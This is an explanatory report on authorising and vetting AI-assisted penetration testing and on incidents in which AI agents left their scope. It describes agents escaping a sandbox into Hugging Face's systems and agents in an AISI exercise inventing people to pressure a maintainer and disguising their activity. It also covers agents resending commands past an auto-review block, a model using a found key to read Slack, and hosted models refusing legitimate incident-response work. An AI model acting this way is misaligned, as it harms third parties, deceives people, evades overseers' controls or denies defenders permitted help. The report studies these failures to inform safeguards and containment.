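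The rewording is better evidence than the raw comparison, but the paper reports no control that resubmitted the refused requests without rewording them. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the fall in refusals could be chance. The 50% figure is even less reliable, because the paper's other rates imply that only about ten requests fell into that group. The keyword method also overcounted refusals, finding them in 50% of a sample of 200 answers, while human readers found them in 35%.

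The models are also old, and none was running in an access tier for security work. The study does show fairly well that telling these models the work was authorised did not help. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. They worry most about agents, because a person can rephrase a refused request, while an agent with a standing note about its authorisation may fail at the task.

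Training a model to believe the claim would be no improvement, because it would help the espionage group as much as the students. The claim has to take a form that a liar can't easily produce.

### What developers ask for and what they could check

OpenAI's rule follows the wording of the American statute, forbidding dual-use activity "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". OpenAI's approval of a user does not count as permission to test anyone's system. In its overview of the programme, as of June 2026, OpenAI told applicants that they might have to describe their organisation, their intended work and the account they would use, but did not mention evidence from the owner of any target.

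Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that each test gets advance approval from "someone with authority over the systems". The sheriff and the state courts would each have claimed that authority. Teams give this confirmation when they apply, before most of the tests exist, so it is a promise about future conduct.

Anthropic's published checklist does not ask testing firms for the same confirmation. They submit an accreditation or a record of flaws they have found. A smaller firm can send a redacted contract or a client reference from the past year, which shows that a client has hired it before. Tarn still needs permission to test, because its tier covers only authorised work. But Tarn attacks other people's systems, while an in-house team mostly attacks its own employer's, so it would make more sense to ask testing firms for the confirmation than in-house teams.

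Anthropic requires technical proof in one case. Customers who reach its models through a cloud provider have to run a command in the cloud account they use for the model, to show that they administer that account. This doesn't prove anything about the target. But Larkfield could similarly show that it administers the machines it rents, and a developer could accept that as evidence of Larkfield's consent.

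For a website, the equivalent is proof of control over the domain name. The developer issues a random code, the owner adds it to the domain's public records, and the developer checks that it is there. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already do this. Larkfield's head of security could add the code in a few minutes, but an intruder posing as Tarn could not pass this check unless he had already taken over Larkfield's domain.

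But controlling a domain name doesn't give a company authority over every machine behind it. An address ending in Larkfield's name may lead to the email company's server, which Larkfield can't authorize anyone to attack. The office servers may have no public name. And the developer would learn from a code in the records that Larkfield had agreed to something, but not that payroll was excluded.

A signed, machine-readable scope would carry that information. Larkfield would write its list of permitted and excluded systems in a format that software can read, add the dates and Tarn's name, and sign the file with a cryptographic key, so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. Pell would attach the file to her session. When she asked the model for help with the payroll password, the developer's software could find the database on the exclusion list and block the request. Of the checks considered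 here, only this one would pass Larkfield's refusal on to the developer. (How to hold an agent to such a file during a test is a separate problem.)

The signature shows which key signed the file, so the developer also has to confirm that the key belongs to Larkfield, perhaps by having Larkfield publish it in its domain records. Even a verified key doesn't prove that its owner has authority over the target. The Iowa courts could have signed a valid file for a building that the sheriff thought was under his authority. Internal addresses are also ambiguous because private networks reuse the same ranges, so 10.0.0.5 might be a server at Larkfield or one at a bank. A dishonest tester could attach Larkfield's file and attack the bank.

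A developer could also phone Larkfield's head of security and ask whether Tarn is working for the company and on which systems. It would have to find the number independently, because a forger would put his own number in the letter. This check would have hindered the espionage group, which would have needed 30 organisations to vouch for it. But calling is slow, and testing firms may not want to give an AI company a list of their clients. Some clients keep a test secret from most of their staff, so a call to the wrong employee could reveal it. A call also doesn't settle who has the authority to approve a test. The Iowa officers had confirmed that the state courts ordered the job, but the sheriff still jailed the testers.

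| Check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Promise to test only with permission | In use at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Confirmation that each test has advance approval | In use at Anthropic, for in-house and government red teams |
| Proof of control over a cloud account | In use at Anthropic for the applicant's own account; only an idea for targets |
| Proof of control over a domain | In use for website certificates; only an idea for checking a target's consent |
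| Signed machine-readable scope | Only an idea; on neither company's published list of requirements |
| Call to the target's owner | Possible with existing contacts; on neither company's published list of requirements |

### Software with no owner to ask

All of these checks assume that the target is a running system that belongs to somebody, but much security research has no such target. Pell could install the old release of the booking software on her own laptop, disconnect it from the internet and look for flaws there. She owns the machine, so she has all the permission that computer-crime law requires. The software's maker may hold the copyright, and its licence may forbid her to take the program apart, but that is a different area of law. (The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith research from a copyright ruling on when people may bypass digital locks.) If the software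 is open source, its licence lets anyone study it.

If a developer asked Pell for proof of permission in this case, she would have nothing useful to give, because there is no domain to check and no client to sign a scope. The developer could call the software's maker, but the maker has no say over what she does on her laptop and may prefer that nobody examine the software.

Ownership of source code is a little easier to verify when the user claims to have written it. Larkfield's programmers could prove that they control the repository for the booking site's code by adding a random string to it, as they would with a domain. Pasting in the source code proves much less, since the code could be stolen. But requiring control of the repository would shut out independent researchers, who find flaws in open-source projects because they see the code as outsiders.

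The exploit Pell writes on her laptop would work against Larkfield and every other business running the same release. An intruder could write it with the same help from a model, and in the United States he might not break any computer-crime law until he connected to someone's site. British law applies earlier, making it an offence to build a tool intending to use it in an attack. But the model's developer would see only a person testing software on a private machine.

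## Vetting the people who get access

A developer that can't check the target has to judge the user. Most countries don't license penetration testers the way they license doctors and pilots, so the developer usually can't just ask for a licence number. Larkfield chose to ask Tarn for background checks and accreditation, but it could lawfully have hired a firm with neither. Instead of licences, the trade relies on private certificates, accreditation of firms and a few government schemes, which check different things.

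### What a tester's credentials show

The exams for two penetration-testing certificates, OSCP and GPEN, test skill, so a criminal with enough skill could pass either one. OffSec, a training company, sets no prerequisites for the OSCP and awards it to anyone who passes the exam. Candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into a small number of vulnerable machines on a simulated network. They may not use ChatGPT or other chatbots, because OffSec wants to measure their own skill at finding and exploiting flaws. GPEN, a certificate from GIAC, requires a supervised three-hour exam of 82 questions, with some tasks on working lab systems.

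CREST accredits whole firms, assessing their written policies and procedures before admitting them and doing a lighter check every year after that. Firms and registered individuals also sign codes of conduct. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) requires consultants to follow the procedures their firm submitted. Clients can report misconduct through a complaints process, but only if they notice it.

Britain's CHECK scheme, which the NCSC runs for tests of government and critical infrastructure, vets each tester more closely. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every tester to hold a professional title in security testing and at least SC-level government security clearance. According to CREST, title holders must also keep a valid technical certificate, so the government scheme relies partly on private exams. Government security services carry out the background checks for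 clearance, according to The Cyber Scheme.

The NCSC also checks whether a firm or its officers have convictions for offences such as fraud, and it samples the firm's work during the year. But the *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (NCSC, 2024) warns customers that the background checks assess risk only at the time they are made, and that membership is no guarantee. The NCSC leaves customers to confirm that a tester's clearance is valid.

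Singapore licenses penetration testers. *CSA Kicks Off Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2022) announced the scheme in April 2022. It covers freelancers and resellers as well as companies, according to GoBusiness's *Penetration Testing Service Licence*. Applicants must be "fit and proper" persons. According to the law firm CNPLaw, they submit a declaration, identity documents and a CV, and every officer of a company fills in a separate form.

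The licence also regulates conduct. Under the conditions in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026), a tester must act honestly, avoid conflicts of interest with the customer, and use what it learns about the customer's systems only for the job. It must report a conviction or civil judgment for fraud or dishonesty within 30 days. It also needs a certificate for the security of its own systems by the end of 2026.

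The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Industry Consultation on the Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* called renewal an important chance to reassess whether a licensee was still fit and proper, and the agency chose a two-year term. In February 2026 it lengthened the term to five years to reduce paperwork. The agency now relies for longer on licensees to report their own convictions between renewals.

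Malaysia followed with its *Cyber Security (Licensing of Cyber Security Service Provider) Regulations 2024*, which took effect that August and also cover penetration testing. Anyone who sells such services without a licence risks a fine of 500,000 ringgit (about $106,000), up to ten years in prison, or both, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

| Credential | Who holds it | What it mainly checks |
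|---|---|---|
| OSCP, GPEN | A person | Skill |
| CREST accreditation | A firm | Written procedures, and a signed promise about conduct |
| CHECK | A firm and each of its testers | Skill, working methods, certain convictions, security clearance |
| Singapore licence | A firm or freelancer | Identity, declarations about the applicant's record, conduct, and the security of its own systems |

### The evidence Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

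Developers rely on these credentials instead of setting their own exams. For Red Team Access, the tier that covers penetration testing, the evidence Anthropic asks for depends on the applicant.

| Applicant | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II audit report or a paid bug bounty at least a year old; the team's name, leader and rough size; proof of skill |
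| Testing firm | One item in the firm's own name: accreditation such as CREST or CHECK; full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams; the authority to issue numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws; or a recent credit there for finding one |
| Smaller firm with none of these | Registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two testers with certificates; a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year |
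| Government red team | The team's name, leader and rough size; proof of skill |

In-house and government teams can prove their skill with public research, a redacted internal report or a certificate such as OSCP. Operators of critical infrastructure must also appear in their sector's registry.

Most of this evidence shows that the applicant is a real organisation that does security work. A credit in the CVE catalogue has one advantage over an exam result, which is that it comes from work on a real flaw. The audit reports are harder to interpret. Companies asked Singapore's agency to accept SOC 2 Type II in place of its own security certificate, and the agency refused because such audits vary in scope and rigour. Anthropic uses the same report for a less demanding purpose, to confirm that an in-house team's employer has a security programme.

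No item in the table covers a tester's criminal record. Anthropic instead requires applicants for the two upper tiers to attest separately that they have background checks in place. The employer does the checking, and one approval at the Red Team tier can cover 75 people. CHECK, by contrast, requires clearance for each tester by name.

An individual applying to Anthropic shows a passport or similar document, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. An individual application can lead only to Defense Access, a tier where organisations do not have to attest to background checks.

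For Specialized Access, Anthropic adds the joint review with the US government. A government may know things about an applicant that certificates don't show, such as a link to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic sets no target time for these reviews, but it aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks (recently longer, because of demand). The joint review also gives the US government a say in who may use these models to test another country's power grid. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

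OpenAI initially put more emphasis on identity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company's April plans as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company preferred objective methods, such as the "know your customer" checks that banks use, and planned to automate them over time.

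Individuals applying for Daybreak Blue must now be 18 or over, verify their identity, and have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is logging in. OpenAI handles organisations separately. Besides identity, OpenAI considers the intended use, the risk and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which somebody has to judge because identity documents don't show it.

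OpenAI's rules on who can get upper-tier access have also moved closer to Anthropic's. In August, OpenAI invited individuals to apply for Daybreak Red, but by December it was accepting applications only from organisations. Some individuals have access as exceptions. If Pell left Tarn to work alone, she could now apply only for the lower tier at either company.

### The incident responders who attacked companies

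In 2025 US prosecutors charged security professionals over ransomware attacks, the kind of crime their employers helped victims deal with. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ryan Goldberg had managed incident response at Sygnia, and Kevin Martin had negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint, according to Security Affairs' *Two US cybersecurity experts sentenced in ransomware case, third awaits July ruling*. They and a third man, Angelo Martino, used a ransomware program called ALPHV BlackCat and agreed to give its makers 20% of any ransom.

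They attacked five American companies in 2023, demanding between $300,000 and about $10 million. Only a medical device maker paid, sending roughly $1.2 million in Bitcoin. They also caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

In a second scheme, BlackCat's operators paid Martino, who negotiated for ransomware victims, to reveal how his employer's clients planned to bargain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* reports five victims of this scheme.

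Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 and received four-year sentences in spring 2026. Martino pleaded guilty in April 2026 and received a 70-month sentence in July. DigitalMint denied any misconduct, fired the two defendants it employed and cooperated with investigators.

The kind of vetting developers now use would probably have let all three men through. They had real identities, real jobs and relevant skills, and the Justice Department's announcements mention no earlier convictions. Incident response falls under Defense Access, Anthropic's easiest tier to enter. The men might not have had to apply themselves, because an organisation's approval can cover its staff. The employer would then have had to spot the problem, and a background check finds only what is already on record.

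We can't tell from this case how often this happens. It does show that knowing who people are lets the authorities punish them afterwards. Goldberg fled abroad, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries. But the prison sentences came more than two years after the attacks, and a developer would want to close an account much sooner.

It is also unclear how much harm a refusal would have prevented. The three men attacked without any developer's approval, using ransomware they got from a gang. Refusing a malicious applicant helps only to the extent that the model would have given him something he couldn't easily get elsewhere.

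### Defenders who don't qualify

The rules also exclude people who would have done no harm. Independent researchers are the clearest example. Neither company accepts their applications for the tier that covers exploit development, whatever their record.

Pell could try to get round this by registering a company. The company would fail Anthropic's test for smaller firms, which requires a year of registration and two certified testers, but it would meet the condition for an ordinary testing firm if it had a recent CVE credit in its own name. Anthropic warns that meeting a condition doesn't guarantee approval. Registering a company wouldn't make Pell any more trustworthy, and a dishonest researcher could do the same.

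Small firms in Singapore similarly complained to the regulator that certification would burden them more than it would large providers. The regulator agreed to study other routes for them but kept the same minimum standard for everyone. A good argument for this is that a two-person firm may hold the same secrets about its clients as a large one, though it has fewer people to share the burden of proving that it keeps them safe.

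Open-source maintainers do better, since both companies admit them to a lower tier. At Anthropic, that tier includes checking whether a reported flaw is real, which is much of what a maintainer needs. Both companies require a paid plan, which may be an obstacle for volunteers. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers them subsidies but doesn't guarantee access. A maintainer who works under a pseudonym would also have to reveal their legal name to the company.

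Better evidence may not help organisations in some countries get access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. In October 2026 Anthropic listed reasons it might turn an organisation down, including the laws the organisation operates under and the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel it to hand over access. Anthropic also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These worries are reasonable, since an honest hospital security team could work in a country whose government can order it to share its account. But a certificate can't remove that risk, and the hospital may face the same attackers as one in a favoured country.

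Vetting systems also make mistakes. In August 2026 a user wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, that approved access had worked until the day before and then vanished. The user now saw a message on OpenAI's website that the account was ineligible or its owner's identity couldn't be verified. The company later said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and told their owners to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. Applicants who fail verification can sometimes retry, but OpenAI's support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. An honest applicant may therefore never learn what to correct. The secrecy has a purpose, because an explanation would also help dishonest applicants improve their second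 attempt.

### The refusals at Hugging Face

Ordinary safeguards can block a defender who has never applied for a special access tier. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, encountered this when it investigated an intrusion by an AI agent in July 2026. Its staff wanted a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. Guardrails on the hosted models they tried first blocked these requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

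The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The team said AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. The first disclosure did not name the hosted models, but in a later report Hugging Face identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

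According to Hugging Face, then, the hosted models did refuse its requests. The company did not say that any access programme had rejected it, and its disclosure does not mention applying to one. OpenAI had been loosening safeguards for approved defenders since February, so Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, overstated the problem when she argued in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading developer offered incident responders a verified way past the guardrails. But a programme helps in an emergency only if the defender has already joined it. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through several internal clusters in a weekend, so even Anthropic's current two-day target for Defense Access would have been slow.

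Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

Developers reply that most defensive work needs no special tier. Anthropic says users can review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts with its generally available models without enrolling. Larkfield's programmers, for example, could use one to fix the booking site. The reply is convincing for everyday work like this, and it means a rejected applicant still has a useful tool.

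OpenAI's reply is weaker for the work Hugging Face was doing. Anthropic places incident response and malware analysis under Defense Access and acknowledges that its classifiers may interrupt some defensive work on an ordinary account. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* points most enterprise teams to Daybreak Blue, which requires approval. The reply amounts to saying that most defenders don't need the top tier, but they still have to pass OpenAI's vetting.

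### Counting both kinds of error

An invented example shows how the errors add up. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a tier and 1% of them are malicious. Vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants but also 5% of the honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 9,900 |
| Admitted | 10 | 9,405 |
| Turned away | 90 | 495 |

Vetting has worked well here by most standards. About one admitted user in 940 is malicious, compared with one applicant in 100. But 85% of the people the developer rejected were honest, because honest applicants far outnumbered malicious ones.

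As vetting gets stricter, it can turn away many more honest applicants for each additional malicious one it stops. Suppose the developer demands more evidence and now rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 15% of the honest ones. It admits five malicious users instead of ten, but turns away 1,485 honest people instead of 495. That is 198 more honest people turned away for each additional malicious user stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage one malicious user does compared with the good one honest user would have done.

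The answer also depends on what share of applicants are malicious. If it were 0.1%, the original vetting would stop nine malicious people and turn away about 500 honest ones. A developer can't easily measure this share, because the malicious users it has failed to catch look like honest ones in its records.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which also changes the numbers. If everyone in the original example could make three attempts with independent results, 27 malicious applicants would get in and only about one honest applicant would still be rejected. Real attempts are not independent, because somebody who sends the same evidence will usually get the same answer. An honest researcher without a company's backing will probably fail every time, while a forger can improve the forged evidence between attempts.

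So far the example treats every malicious user as equally dangerous. An attacker working by hand can target only a limited number of companies in a month. If each of the ten malicious users in the example could direct 30 agents, each against a different company, together they could attack 300 companies at once. The espionage group that misused Claude Code did something similar against roughly 30 organisations. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, an unofficial wiki page and so a weaker source, describes one operator using two AI platforms against nine government targets in about seven weeks.

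Honest users can run many agents too, so wrongly rejecting them also does more harm. A maintainer who scans a popular program with 30 agents may protect millions of people. But for most defenders, the benefit levels off sooner. Larkfield has one booking site, two databases and six office servers, and once a few agents have searched them, another adds little. A thief, who doesn't need permission, can send each new agent to a new victim.

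A developer could therefore limit how many agents a newly approved user may run at once. This would reduce the damage a wrongly approved user could do without turning away additional honest applicants, though it would slow down the maintainer.

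## Scope and rules of engagement when an AI agent does the testing

Once a developer has approved Pell, she may hand much of a night's work to an agent, which then chooses which machine to attack next, which tool to try and when to give up. Larkfield and Tarn wrote their rules for a person, who would fill in much of what the rules leave out.

Suppose that on the fourth night Pell finds that the booking site sends patients' phone numbers to a company that texts them appointment reminders. The company is on neither of Larkfield's lists. Pell leaves it alone, because Larkfield can't consent for another business, and notes the connection in her report. The same week, Larkfield's staff install a seventh office server. It plainly belongs to the client, but the authorisation letter covers only six, so she rings the head of security before touching it. The rules also don't forbid her from befriending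 a receptionist under a false name and asking for a password, but she knows without being told that a clinic that hired her to test its servers did not mean to allow this.

The list can be short because Pell understands its purpose and can phone someone about anything it doesn't cover. An AI agent given the same list may not understand its purpose or have anyone to contact.

### Prompts, barriers and training

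Tarn can put Larkfield's rules, including every exclusion, in the agent's prompt, which contains the model's instructions. This takes a few minutes. A good model will interpret "do not open patient records" about as well as Pell does, but nothing forces it to comply.

A technical limit works whether or not the model follows the rules. Tarn could send all the agent's traffic through a gateway, a program that passes on connections to permitted addresses and drops the rest. If Larkfield had signed a machine-readable scope, the gateway could take its settings from that file and restrict the agent to the listed addresses, the hours of 8 p.m. to 5 a.m., and one password guess per account per hour.

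Other clauses are harder to enforce this way. Looking at the structure of the patient database and opening a patient's record both require connecting to the same server, so a gateway that checks addresses can't allow one and block the other. Keeping the agent out of the payroll database is even harder. After the agent breaks into the booking server, it can run commands there that reach whatever the booking server can reach. Only the traffic to the booking server passes through Tarn's gateway, and that traffic is permitted. To protect payroll, Larkfield would need a barrier inside its own network, and it hired Tarn partly to find out where such barriers are missing.

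A second model can check some of what a gateway can't. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has an auto-review mode in which another model examines risky commands before they run and can block them. The agent still has to accept the decision. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a block in 5% of trials at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by resending nearly the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

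Some technical limits apply to where users connect from. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that, by default, requests to the model through OpenAI's developer interface must come from approved networks. This makes a stolen account harder to use, but it doesn't restrict what the agent attacks.

The developer can also train the model to follow whatever list of permitted systems it gets and to treat unlisted systems as off limits. The training can't include Larkfield's own list, which didn't exist when the model was trained and won't apply to Tarn's next client. Tarn can write a prompt or set up a gateway itself, but only the developer can do this training.

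### The exercise that reached strangers

In July 2026, three cases came to light in which agents left their scope during security tests. One was at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was comparing two simulated networks and ran seven models against them in 122 total runs.

OpenAI (2026) described the task because one of its models was involved. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden flag. Their prompt identified the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. They also had live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but nobody had told them what else they could or couldn't do with it.

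In ten of the runs, agents targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files and messages to real people. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

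The two actions by Sol came from one of its 35 runs. The other 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the remaining five models stayed in scope in all 44 of theirs. These numbers are too small to rank the models. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public notes and accounts that later agents found and used.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and they ended every run within an hour of the alert. They caught it through general network monitoring, since nobody had built a monitor for the test itself.

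Pell could have worked safely from the same prompt. She would have downloaded her tools without assuming that internet access allowed her to deceive a volunteer programmer. AISI had expected similar restraint from the models. It says it had not been clear until then that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) needed such instructions. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior", like that of a genie in a story who grants the wish as worded and ignores everything the wisher took for granted.

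The task also gave the agents a reason to go outside the scope. In a number of runs, a fault in the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the scope. If Pell can't get into a system, she writes that down, and the client is pleased. The agents had to find a flag and could not finish by reporting that they had failed. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also went outside the scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

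A proper rules-of-engagement document would have filled the most obvious gap. It would have allowed downloads from the internet, forbidden opening accounts, attacking anything or contacting anyone, and covered what to do when the task looked impossible. AISI's own changes rely less on written rules, because it thinks good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay inside. It is adding finer network controls, requiring a reason each time a test gets internet access, and building monitors that can block an action while a test is running. It will also check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

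AISI stresses that it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the tests did not reflect what the public can access. That is less reassuring for penetration testers, because access tiers such as Daybreak Blue loosen the same safeguards.

### A fictional company with a real address

Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI and other developers, mistakenly told its agents that they had no internet access. The test environment was misconfigured, and the agents could reach the internet. In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real domain. A model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation, and operated the site with login credentials it had found. When OpenAI described the case on 4 August, Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data, but its audit was not finished.

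A rule about using the internet would not have helped here, because the model had been given the wrong facts and had no reason to think the rule applied. The ownership check that Pell ran on Larkfield's addresses would probably have caught the mistake, because anyone at Irregular who looked up the fictional company's domain would have found a real owner. Internet standards also reserve endings such as ".test" for names that can never belong to a real site.

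This mistake is more dangerous with an agent than with a person. Pell might notice that a supposedly invented company had real customers and wonder whether the company was real. An agent in a capture-the-flag exercise has good reason to think everything it sees is part of the game, and may have attacked hundreds of invented companies in training.

After these two cases, OpenAI said it would review how it and its outside testers agree on scope, decide on internet access and set the conditions for stopping a test. Scarfone and colleagues' 2008 template for rules of engagement includes most of these topics.

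### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hosted models had refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate an intruder that came from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test, in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. But the agents could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

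From 8 July, according to the reconstruction in OpenAI's technical report, agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the service. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. They used credentials that other people had left exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets and to download four private code repositories. The compromise lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in.

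The agents escaped the same way an agent on Larkfield's booking server could get into payroll. OpenAI had blocked their direct path out, but left them access to a machine that had its own.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Persistence is useful in a tester, since a first attempt often fails. But ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and some may be impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in notes they left for one another on the package service. The longer OpenAI let the agents work, the more likely they were to join in the activity.

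Training had also rewarded this kind of conduct. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and got its reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over part of the research model's training. A developer that trains a model on broken tasks can therefore unintentionally teach it to go outside its scope.

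OpenAI had given these agents only light, generic instructions. When it later ran preliminary experiments with the fuller instructions and software it uses in its products, attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The wording of the instructions therefore probably mattered a great deal, even for models that training had pushed toward bad behavior. OpenAI also found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs the company checked.

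A stop rule might have helped even earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. They traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Larkfield's rules specify in advance when to stop, whom to call and who may let testing resume, so an on-call engineer doesn't have to weigh the value of the test against a danger that is hard to see.

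OpenAI intervened on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package service and staff discovered that they had taken control of it. The company took the service offline and closed the routes it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day the agents began getting out by a new route. No document could have listed a flaw that nobody had found, but a stricter rule on restarting would have given staff more time to find the agents' notes to one another, whose significance was not apparent to the people in charge.

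Irregular has seen similar behaviour outside hacking exercises. It built agents on publicly available models and watched them exploit flaws, disable security defences and get secrets past software meant to stop leaks. It lists obstacles in the agent's environment and feedback between agents among the contributing factors, and both were present in OpenAI's tests.

Technical barriers will also have to keep improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The designers had strengthened the network's security and planted no way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A sandbox that would have contained Sol in July may not contain these models.

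### Measuring whether a model stays in scope

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot. It gives the agent one of the hardest ExploitGym problems and places a second copy of the prize for solving it on a service that supports the test. Taking that copy requires some effort, but much less than solving the problem. Any attack on the supporting service counts as leaving the scope.

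OpenAI published one set of results with GPT-6 Astra in September and another with GPT-6 Cyber, the more restricted model, in November. The September results below are for the highest reasoning setting. In November, OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Cyber with deployment safety instructions, the standing directions a model gets when it is in use.

| Results | Model | Left its scope | Per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
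| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 5,540 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0 |
| November, without instructions | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% | 551 |
| November, without instructions | GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% | 7 |
| November, with instructions | GPT-6 Cyber | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate is a tenth of Sol's, even though it is built on Sol. Its extra training may explain part of the difference, but the two sets of results may also differ in their settings, so it is safer to compare models only within a set. Within each set, the newer model did far better. GPT-6 Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs and left the honeypot alone in the rest, as Pell does when she reports that she couldn't get in.

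A small error rate matters more for agents than for people because a firm can run so many agents. Suppose Tarn ran 30 a night for ten nights. At GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate, about 17 of the 300 runs would leave the scope. At GPT-6 Cyber's rate, the chance of at least one run leaving the scope would be about one in five. The real figures might well be lower, because Larkfield's systems are probably easier than the honeypot problems and an agent that can make progress has less reason to stray.

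If an agent never strays in *n* independent runs, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate of straying is below 3/*n*. Riley doesn't give the number of runs in the November test, but GPT-6 Cyber's rate of 0.07% without the instructions is possible only with at least 1,334. If OpenAI ran that many with the instructions as well, the observed zero would rule out only rates above about 0.22%. The rate without the instructions was already below that limit, so the zero could easily be luck and would not show that the instructions had helped. With 30,000 runs, the limit would fall to 0.01%, and a zero would be much stronger evidence that they had.

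Repeating the same test would still provide little evidence about other situations. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero result doesn't prove that the model would respect every limit in real work. The test included only two planted services, and only around unusually difficult problems. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to match the honeypot, so the result is some evidence that the model learned a general lesson. But Astra often reasoned during the test about whether the task was deliberately impossible, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

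Other tests in the same document found that Astra sometimes oversteps. When an office system denied it access to something, OpenAI wanted it to stop, but in 19% of trials it looked for another way to do the task. Sol did so in 64%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra doing the work, and its monitor flagged 34 responses as seriously misaligned. In one, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret key in the settings of a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat program, though nothing in the conversation permitted it to take the key. Pell was in the same position when she found the payroll password, and she asked before using it.

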